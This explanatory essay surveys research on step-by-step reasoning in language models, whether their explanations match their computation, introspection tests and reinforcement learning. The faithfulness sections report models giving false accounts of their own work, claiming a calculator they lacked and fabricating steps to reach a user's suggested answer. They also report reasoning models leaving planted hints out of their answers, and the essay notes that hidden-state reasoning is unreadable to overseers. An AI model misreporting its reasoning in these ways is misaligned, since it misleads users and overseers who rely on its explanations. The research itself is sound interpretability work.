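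In *Why think step by step?*, Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman (2023) proposed that intermediate steps help when training texts show only closely related variables together. They proved that, for a simple chain of variables where the training texts show only neighbours together, going through the intermediate variables gives a less biased estimate of the last one than predicting it directly. They then trained a transformer on samples from larger networks, each showing only some of the variables. Intermediate steps helped only when the samples grouped variables that strongly influence one another. With such samples, the model also needed much less data than a model that saw all the variables every time.

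Ordinary text probably has this structure, because a page tends to stay on one subject. But the explanation has limits, because a network can learn to chain some facts within a single pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, got from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing "Texas".

A written step can make the next prediction easier without making it correct. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove that if the reasoning in the training data carries information about the answers that follow it, a model that fits the data closely enough will write reasoning that does too. But the data may contain reasoning that leads to wrong answers, and a model can become more certain of a wrong answer with every step. In tests of 16 open models on four sets of questions, growing certainty in base models was not a reliable sign that the right answer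 was gaining probability. The connection was generally stronger after supervised fine-tuning and training for reasoning, but could weaken on problems that were too hard for the model.

### Thinking in dots

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman tested whether extra tokens have to be meaningful to help a model. They trained small transformers to decide whether a list contains three items that add to zero. On long lists, a transformer that had to answer at once did badly, but one that could first produce a row of dots solved the task.

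Each dot gives the network another position at which to compute, so different dots can check different combinations at the same time. But dots cannot lengthen the chain of dependent steps. The state at a dot can use only lower-layer states from earlier positions, and since every dot is the same, feeding one back in at the bottom layer carries no result. Fixed-depth transformers therefore stay within TC0 even with a polynomial number of filler tokens, as *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves. In the cups example, dots should help less than written orders such as "B E C D A", which do carry a result.

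The networks did not easily learn to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues had to include training examples in which the written steps could be worked out in parallel, and examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not teach the skill. Their result establishes that a network can do useful computation while writing meaningless text, but it is weak evidence that ordinary language models do this. It also does not show whether the meaningful steps a model writes are faithful to its computation.

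Repeating the question may help in a similar way. In 2025, Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues reported that repetition improves the answers of models that do not write out reasoning. Every word in the second copy can attend to the whole question, which the causal mask prevents in the first.

### Reasoning in hidden states

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, whereas the hidden state that produced it consists of thousands of numbers. Some researchers therefore feed the hidden state back into the model instead of the token.

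In the method called Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the last hidden state becomes the next input vector, and the model produces text only when it is ready to answer. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 this way, gradually replacing written steps with hidden ones:

| Method | School mathematics problems | Logic puzzles that require search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer at once | 16.5% | 76.7% |
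| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Hidden-state steps | 34.1% | 97.0% |

Experiments have found signs that a hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written step commits the model to one. Keeping several options would help in a search, but written steps still gave better results on the mathematics problems tested.

Another approach repeats layers. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters in which one block of layers can run as many times as the user chooses. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with more repetitions, up to a point. In theory, repeating a block about log n times is enough for the doubling method on the cups, so such a model could use that method without writing out the orders.

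With hidden steps, the model can no longer make all its predictions in one pass during training, because each step needs the hidden state from the step before. People also cannot read hidden steps the way they can read written reasoning, which gives them something to check even if it leaves things out.

### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that writing one token at a time makes long answers unreliable. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then

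p(n tokens all correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. If this held for written reasoning, every extra step would add a chance of failure along with the extra computation.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token, and impossible to repair. Errors are not equally likely at every token, because most tokens finish a word or could have been different without harm. Research that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues cite finds that uncertainty is concentrated at a few points where the reasoning could go different ways. If a 1,000-token answer can go wrong only at ten such points, with a 1% risk at each, it will be correct about 90% of the time.

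In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested whether models' errors are independent. They gave models a table of words and numbers, and on each turn asked them to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so mistakes came from carrying out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained mistakes of their own. Larger models had this problem too. Errors are therefore not independent, and the dependence makes matters worse than LeCun's formula implies. This also fits the common worry about teacher forcing.

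Reasoning models largely avoided this effect. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, while models that answered without written reasoning managed only a few.

Sinha and colleagues also solved the formula for task length. If each step is right with probability p, a model has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement in per-step accuracy that hardly shows on a short test can therefore multiply the length of task a model can finish.

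Repairing errors changes the outcome more than avoiding them does. Suppose that at each step, an answer that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. In the long run, the answer is on track for a fraction r/(e + r) of the steps. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, that is about 95%, however many more steps follow. A reasoning model repairs its answer in this way when it checks a sum, finds a mistake and redoes the sum.

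Data on longer tasks give LeCun's formula some support. The research group METR measured how often AI agents completed software tasks that take people from seconds to hours. Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that the results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need, which makes the success rate fall exponentially with task length. But the failure rate kept dropping, and the task length at which agents succeeded half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

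By late 2026, AI systems were producing correct work that was longer than the formula would allow at any plausible error rate. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Without repair, even odds of getting every line right would require an error rate of about one in 25 million lines. The checker explains much of the difference, because it exposes faulty lines and the system can try again. An essay or a legal opinion has no such checker, so an early mistake is more likely to survive and lead to others.

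## How models explain, and whether their explanations match what they computed

A chatbot can explain why ice floats, and it can explain how it got an answer it has just given. These are different abilities, although both produce fluent text. A physicist can check the explanation about ice, but the explanation of the answer describes a computation inside the network, and a reader can't tell from the text whether that computation took place.

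Next-token training directly rewards a model for learning how explanations fit together. Suppose a textbook contains the sentence "Ice floats because it is less dense than water, and if it were denser, lakes would freeze from the bottom up." A model that uses the first half of the sentence to predict "bottom" has a lower loss on that word than one that ignores it. Textbooks, court judgments and forum answers are full of sentences that follow from earlier ones in this way, so this ability improves prediction on all of them.

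Training text can teach a model to describe its own computation only by example, because the people who wrote the text were not describing what this network computes. When a pupil in a story tells her teacher how she added two numbers, the correct next token comes from the pupil's explanation, regardless of what the network did with those numbers. The loss therefore rewards a model for predicting what people say about their sums, and does not reward it for examining its own hidden states.

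### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a clear mismatch between explanation and computation when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". The model uses two parallel paths, one to estimate the sum and one to find its last digit. In the first, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths favour 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

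The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer "95" again within this conversation and found the same two paths as before.

The model also uses the last-digit feature when it hasn't been asked to add anything. The feature is active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can get the year by adding the volume number to 1959 (volume 36 appeared in 1995). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

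Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. This fits the training loss, which rewards predicting the text people wrote. But the evidence is one example from a small model, and the tracing method misses much of the computation, so we can't rule out that the model also does something like carrying.

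### Three chains of thought

Claude 3.5 Haiku described how it did addition after it had answered. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, so it is more likely to match the computation. A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced one faithful example and two unfaithful ones.

In the faithful example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and its internal features showed that it had computed this. In the second example, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation.

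In the third case, the prompt contained the same cosine and a user's suggestion that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's steps changed to reach the new one. Changing the suggestion in the square-root problem did not change the result, so this test distinguishes the invented cosine from the real square root, even though they look alike on the page.

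### Tests with planted hints

Anthropic says it takes a person several hours to trace a model's computation on a prompt of a few dozen words, so most studies use a quicker test. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models prompts in which, for example, the positions of the sample questions' answers followed a pattern, or an authority figure favoured one option. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, these features swayed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. Those models had no special training for long reasoning, but in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When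 a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint on 498 questions. The rate at which models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model family and type of training predicted it better than size did. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

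These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges whether a response mentions a hint. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. But the spread from about 40% to 90% is too large to dismiss as an effect of the classification method.

A reasoning model usually writes its chain of thought in a separate "thinking" text and then gives the user a shorter answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked", in 10,506 responses that followed a misleading hint:

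| Where the hint words appeared | Share of responses |
| --- | --- |
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The search is crude because its list includes words such as "pattern" and "source", which can appear in a long thinking text for other reasons. But the gap between the two texts is large, and none of 819 answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contained a hint word. For most of these models, the explanation that a user reads leaves out an influence that the thinking text often mentions.

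### What a missing hint shows

An explanation can leave something out without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test does not distinguish omission from falsehood, and that any short account of a computation spread over a whole network has to omit most of it. They tested three small models that failed the hint test at least 80% of the time. When they replaced the failing chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so those chains had affected the answer.

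When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses to a question mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the two Llama models. Sampling more responses made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

These results show that leaving out a hint is weak evidence that the written steps didn't affect the answer. They are less helpful to a reader who wants to know why the model gave its answer. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses would mention it 89% of the time, but most users see only one response. A chain can also affect the answer and still mislead the reader, as in the example of the invented cosine. Lack of space does not seem to explain the omissions in larger models, since Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful chains were longer than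 faithful ones.

Hard problems provide a better defence of written reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b settle on an answer. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: by probing the hidden states, by cutting the chain short and making the model answer immediately, and by having another language model read the text so far.

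On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the text gave no answer until later. The models were writing out deliberations on questions they had in effect already answered. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probe's and the text reader's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap differed less between the two tests, at 0.435 and 0.227.

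This is expected if hard questions need more dependent steps than a single pass provides. A model that needs its written steps has to put real intermediate results in them, so they reveal more about how it reached the answer. Backtracking and sudden realisations also appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so they were not just a learned style. But necessary steps can still leave out something that influenced them. For example, a planted hint may affect which of two plausible approaches a model tries, and every step after that may be genuine.

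People misreport their reasons too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in experiments Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. In one experiment, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings and then praised its quality. So a false explanation of an answer doesn't show that the answer was produced without reasoning, or we would have to say the same of people. But a model's explanation, like a person's, needs other evidence to support it.

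### Can a model detect its own hidden states?

An accurate self-report must depend on the state it describes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first posted in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model's self-reports do so by putting a known "thought" into the model. He recorded the hidden states that a word such as "bread" produces, subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting vector to the model's hidden states during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

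A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the thought from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The same vectors did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it more likely to agree.

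Later work on open models suggests that a model can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large models. Qwen3-235B's highest rates at any layer were 53.9% for reporting an injection and 13.9% for naming the right concept. Llama 3.1 405B's were 31.7% and 12.9%. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the concept.

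At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself, so some of these reports were not introspection. Even at a layer where it was more likely to report an injection in itself, an injection made it agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior.

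The ability to detect injections does not seem to come from next-token training alone. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that the base version of Gemma 3 27B produced false alarms in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about the same as its detection rate in trials with one. In Olmo 3.1, supervised fine-tuning did not help, but after preference tuning the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by about ten percentage points. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone did not work, so the comparison with worse responses seems to matter.

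Models may also detect more than they report. When the same researchers removed a direction in Gemma's hidden states that is linked to refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from changing the prompt. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, with almost no increase in false alarms.

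With the right data, the ordinary next-token loss can teach a model to detect changes in its own hidden states. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) trained small models on examples in which they had to identify the sentence where their hidden states had been altered. The correct next token in these examples depends on what is happening inside the network.

A model's ability to detect an injected vector doesn't show that it can report how it added 36 and 59. For ordinary questions, the evidence is mixed on whether models have information about themselves that an outsider lacks. In a study by Felix Binder and colleagues, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did after being trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements of whether sentences are grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other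 models'. A model can also seem to report its sampling temperature correctly, but according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), these reports follow the style of the text it has just written, which an outsider can also read.

### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

If an explanation names the real cause of an answer, changing that cause should change the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, turned this into a test that works on ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number below "max" and adds "min" to it. In 26 of 30 responses, the model wrote that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually gives 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in one of 30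 responses. This supports the explanation that the original names had misled it.

An AI system collected thousands of such cases, and Karvonen and colleagues used them to test three tools that read hidden states. None of the tools helped another model predict which edits would change the behaviour. Their output usually described both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected the two. Training models on the results of these experiments worked better. The models became better at predicting whether an edit would change their own answer, including in the hint test, which was not part of the training. They may have improved by learning general facts about how models behave, without access to their own hidden states.

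Editing the prompt would not easily show that the model's explanation of 36 + 59 differs from its computation, because carrying the 1 and combining two paths give the same sums. Researchers had to intervene inside the network to show what the model was doing. The explanation is still a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, since anyone can check the steps. That may be all a reader needs for a sum or a proof. It is not enough when a model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason, because the model may have based its decision on the applicant's name even if the income really is too low under the bank's rules.

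## What reinforcement learning adds to next-token training

A base model that reads "What is 17 × 24?" gives some probability to a correct calculation, some to a wrong one and some to another exam question. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes these probabilities so that the model's own attempts pass an automatic check more often. The model still writes one token at a time, but training now maximises

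J = E[ r(x, y) ]

where x is a problem, y is a whole attempt sampled from the model, and r is 1 if the attempt passes the check and 0 if it fails.

### One round of training

A widely used method is GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One round on a single problem goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts, often eight or 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 408. (If the task is to write code, it runs tests.) Suppose two of eight attempts are right.
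3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets an "advantage" of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
4. Training raises the log-probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage.

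Ordinary next-token training raises the log-probability of every token in text the model did not write, and it weights every token equally. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model instead trains on its own attempts at a problem, for example eight at a time. Each attempt gets an advantage, based on how its score compares with the group's average, which determines whether training raises or lowers the log-probability of its tokens and by how much. The updated model then writes new attempts. Developers need the correct answer to score the attempts, but they don't need a worked solution. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

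The check covers only the final answer, so a mistaken step in a right attempt also becomes more likely. Comparing attempts at the same problem partly corrects this. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that the net push on a step is proportional to the share of right attempts that contain it minus the share of wrong attempts that do. A step that occurs in half of the right attempts and 80% of the wrong ones therefore becomes less likely.

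### Learning parity from rare worked answers

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task on which next-token training stalls and reinforcement learning quickly succeeds. The input is a list of d bits, and the answer is their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, a short response gives only the answer, 1. A long response gives the parity after each bit, 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last entry is the answer.

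Each entry in a long answer is easy to learn because it depends only on the previous entry and the next bit. A short answer depends on all four bits at once, and if only three are known, both possible answers are equally likely. A network that has learned only part of the rule therefore predicts no better than one that has learned none of it.

A share p of the training texts had long answers and the rest had short ones. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, transformers trained on almost 13 million sequences still did no better than guessing when the software always chose the most probable token. The obstacle was the number of examples, which researchers believe must grow exponentially with the number of bits for a network to learn parity from short answers. The transformers were deep enough, since even a shallow one can compute parity in one pass. With only 11 or 12 bits, next-token training eventually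 worked.

The networks had learned to write long answers. When the software sampled from the probabilities, a quarter of the answers were long and correct, as in the training data, and the rest were short guesses, so accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 62.5%. Always taking the most probable token did worse because a short answer can look like the start of a long one. Long answers always begin with the first bit, and short ones match it half the time, so the first token equals the first bit with probability 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625. After such a token, the answer continues with probability 0.25/0.625 = 0.4 and ends with probability 0.6. The network therefore writes the first bit and stops, which is right for 1, 0, 1, 1 but wrong for 1, 0, 1, 0. Stopping is more probable whenever long answers make up less than a third of the training data, and the experiments showed the same threshold.

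Reinforcement learning changes the proportions. In the simplest method tested, the software discards the wrong answers and trains the network on the remaining ones with the ordinary next-token loss. All the long answers survive, but only half of the short ones do, so the share of long answers becomes

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

This doubles the odds of a long answer in every round. If 25% of answers are long at the start, the share rises to 40% after one round, which is above the threshold. Reaching the threshold takes six rounds from a starting share of 1%, and 19 rounds from one in a million.

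Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model made of linear predictors, the whole procedure is efficient if long answers are not exponentially rare. A share of 1/d² of the texts is enough, where d is the number of bits. For 50 bits, that is one text in 2,500. If the share were 2⁻ᵈ, only about one text in 10¹⁵ would have a long answer, so the model would have practically no chance to learn from one or to write one.

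GPT-2 showed the same pattern when trained from scratch to multiply five-digit numbers, with a quarter of the training examples including written working. Accuracy stayed near zero during next-token training and rose to almost 100% with reinforcement learning. With seven-digit numbers and working in only a tenth of the examples, the network never learned the written method, so reinforcement learning could not strengthen it.

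Answers grew longer during reinforcement learning, as they often do in reasoning models, because long answers were right more often. The depth limit of a single pass cannot explain the increase for parity.

### Base models with many attempts

The parity result fits two opposing views of reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from chance to 100%, which looks like a new ability, but the network was already writing complete solutions a quarter of the time, so the training may have only made an existing ability more reliable.

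Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If reinforcement learning only makes rare solutions common, it should raise the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) and leave pass@256 about the same.

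Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images, though the starting models for programming and images had already had some fine-tuning. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

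Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems. Code tests are also very hard to pass by guessing. Unlike reinforcement learning, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised its scores no matter how many attempts it was given.

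If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on solutions that the base model already favours, better sampling should have a similar effect without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by sampling whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose a model can start with A, which leads to one answer of probability 0.4, or with B, which leads to three answers of probability 0.2 each. Squaring the first-token probabilities favours B, by 0.36 to 0.16, but squaring the whole-answer probabilities favours A, by 0.16 to 0.12, because each answer after B is only half as likely as the one after A.

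Nobody can list every possible answer, so the software approximates this. It picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps the new version or the old one with a chance that depends on how probable each is. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were:

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
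| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sampling by whole-answer probability | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature alone produced two thirds of reinforcement learning's gain in mathematics. The full method nearly matched the model trained with reinforcement learning in mathematics and science and beat it in programming, but it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. So for this model, reinforcement learning mainly made existing abilities reliable and usable with fewer tokens.

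### Why trained models lose some problems

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable.

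They attribute the losses to which problems training focuses on. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, its pass@256 is already close to 1, so more training on it can barely raise that figure but still narrows the range of solutions the model tries. On two of the harder tests, training for 20 passes through the data instead of five raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Rare solutions are especially likely to be lost. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of rounds, and training on other problems may meanwhile make the solution rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that such problems are most at risk.

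Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, making those wrong attempts less likely. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Within 256 attempts, a related method solved 19 of the 30 problems in a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for ordinary GRPO. The decline is therefore avoidable, although a lead of three problems over the base model is small. It is also unclear how much of the gain is new ability. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the base model could probably already solve some of the problems that seemed beyond it, but only rarely.

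### New combinations of old skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that earlier studies found no new skills from reinforcement learning because they used tasks on which base models already do well. They first used next-token training to teach a model invented operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on single operations improved the model's performance on those operations but did not teach it to combine them. Reinforcement learning on simple combinations did, and the skill extended to more complex combinations and to a different task whose basic operations the model had already learned.

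This helps explain some negative results. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues found the same for training on single operations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of linked problems scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems alone.

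Abdulsalam and colleagues examined how such skills form. They trained a small transformer on an artificial system of rules for shortening strings, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded that limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterward, it solved some of them within 16 attempts.

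The trained model had merged rules into shortcuts. For example, it turned "bae" into "a" in one step, combining the two rules above. Training only on successful attempts also produced shortcuts, but many were invalid. Shortcuts formed reliably only if the base model's training had included several shortening steps in a row.

They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model correctly replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X in seven of nine circuits, though no training problem had required this shortcut. This is good evidence of a new procedure. But the problems were hard because of the tight token limit, so the model learned a shorter method for problems whose individual steps it could already do.

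*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. The researchers taught models to solve equations in an unfamiliar number system by working forwards, backwards or both. With reinforcement learning, the model taught both methods learned to choose the better one for each problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models taught only one method levelled off at 50% to 60%, and none discovered the other. The dispute is partly about terminology, since Krishnamurthy and colleagues count longer chains of known steps as an improvement of an old strategy, while Yuan and colleagues count them as a new skill.

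Reinforcement learning can make a problem solvable in practice by raising the probability of steps the model could already take. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so the base model can in principle produce any solution, but some are too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right 25% of the time, independently of the others. The whole solution then has a probability of about one in a million, and 1,024 attempts would almost certainly miss it. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model produces the whole solution about 35% of the time.

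### Forgetting and longer training

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, try to explain why studies disagree. They find that reinforcement learning usually keeps a network close enough to its base model that a linear approximation around the original weights predicts its outputs well. As a result, performance improves on easy problems first. Training on hard problems does more to extend what the model can solve, but long training on them makes it forget easy ones. These losses can hide the gains in mathematics, where base models already solve a lot, whereas in an unfamiliar domain the model has little to forget.

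Results from longer training fit this explanation. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that unusually long training of a small reasoning model produced gains of 54.8% on logic puzzles but only 14.7% in mathematics and 13.9% in programming. These figures alone do not show whether the original model could have solved the puzzles with more attempts.

The comparison is also changing because recent base models have often been trained on worked reasoning before any reinforcement learning. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on one such model, notes that two others, from Qwen and Nvidia, can solve difficult tasks without examples in the prompt, though they sometimes succeed only rarely. Most of the controlled experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Outsiders cannot repeat them on the systems that produced the mathematical results of 2026, because the base models of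 those systems are not public.

The evidence suggests that brief reinforcement learning on familiar mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, while making its solutions somewhat less varied. It also suggests that training on problems that require new combinations of skills can teach the model procedures that the base model almost never produces, provided that the base model already has the component skills.

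### Is "next-token predictor" a misleading name?

*Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, published on the blog BorisTheBrave in May 2026, accepts the term as a description of how base models are trained, but objects to using it as evidence that a chatbot cannot do some task or is only guessing. Its main argument is that reinforcement learning scores whole responses, so the finished model is no longer predicting any particular token. It compares writing to driving, where a driver makes one turn at a time but a list of the turns reveals little about how the driver chose the route.

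Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving the parity task while making it much worse at predicting its training text. Suppose it leaves a network writing long answers 99% of the time, although only 25% of the training texts have them. The network's average loss on whether a text has a long or a short answer is then 3.46 nats, compared with 0.56 for a network that matches the data. Calling its probabilities predictions is therefore misleading.

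A reader replied under the essay that people who use the label know about reinforcement learning, but mean that prediction is still a very large part of how developers make these models, and that this explains many of the models' weaknesses, such as skills that vary with the available training data. The research on new abilities partly supports this reply. Reinforcement learning failed where the base model lacked the necessary parts, and better sampling got much of the same performance from a base model. The essay therefore goes too far in crediting reinforcement learning with much of the models' "intelligent" behaviour.

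But the reply concerns where a model's abilities come from, while people often use the label to argue about the limits of those abilities. A model's weaknesses may also have other causes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems that a program can check. A model may therefore be better at mathematics than at writing history essays because programs can check mathematics more reliably, even if the training data cover both equally well.

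## Tests meant to separate reasoning from pattern matching

Researchers take a problem that a language model can solve, change something that should make no difference to anyone who reasons it through, and measure whether accuracy falls. For example, a pupil who can solve a word problem about picking kiwis can solve it whether the picker is called Oliver or Sofia, and whether there are 44 kiwis or 47. Other tests change the wording or how common the task is. A related kind of test keeps the method the same but makes the problem longer.

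If accuracy falls, the model probably relied in part on whatever changed. But it may still have been reasoning, because the new version may be harder in a way nobody noticed, and people also make more mistakes with unfamiliar material. Such a test is informative only if a pattern matcher would fail it much more often than a reasoner who sometimes makes mistakes.

### Likely and unlikely messages in code

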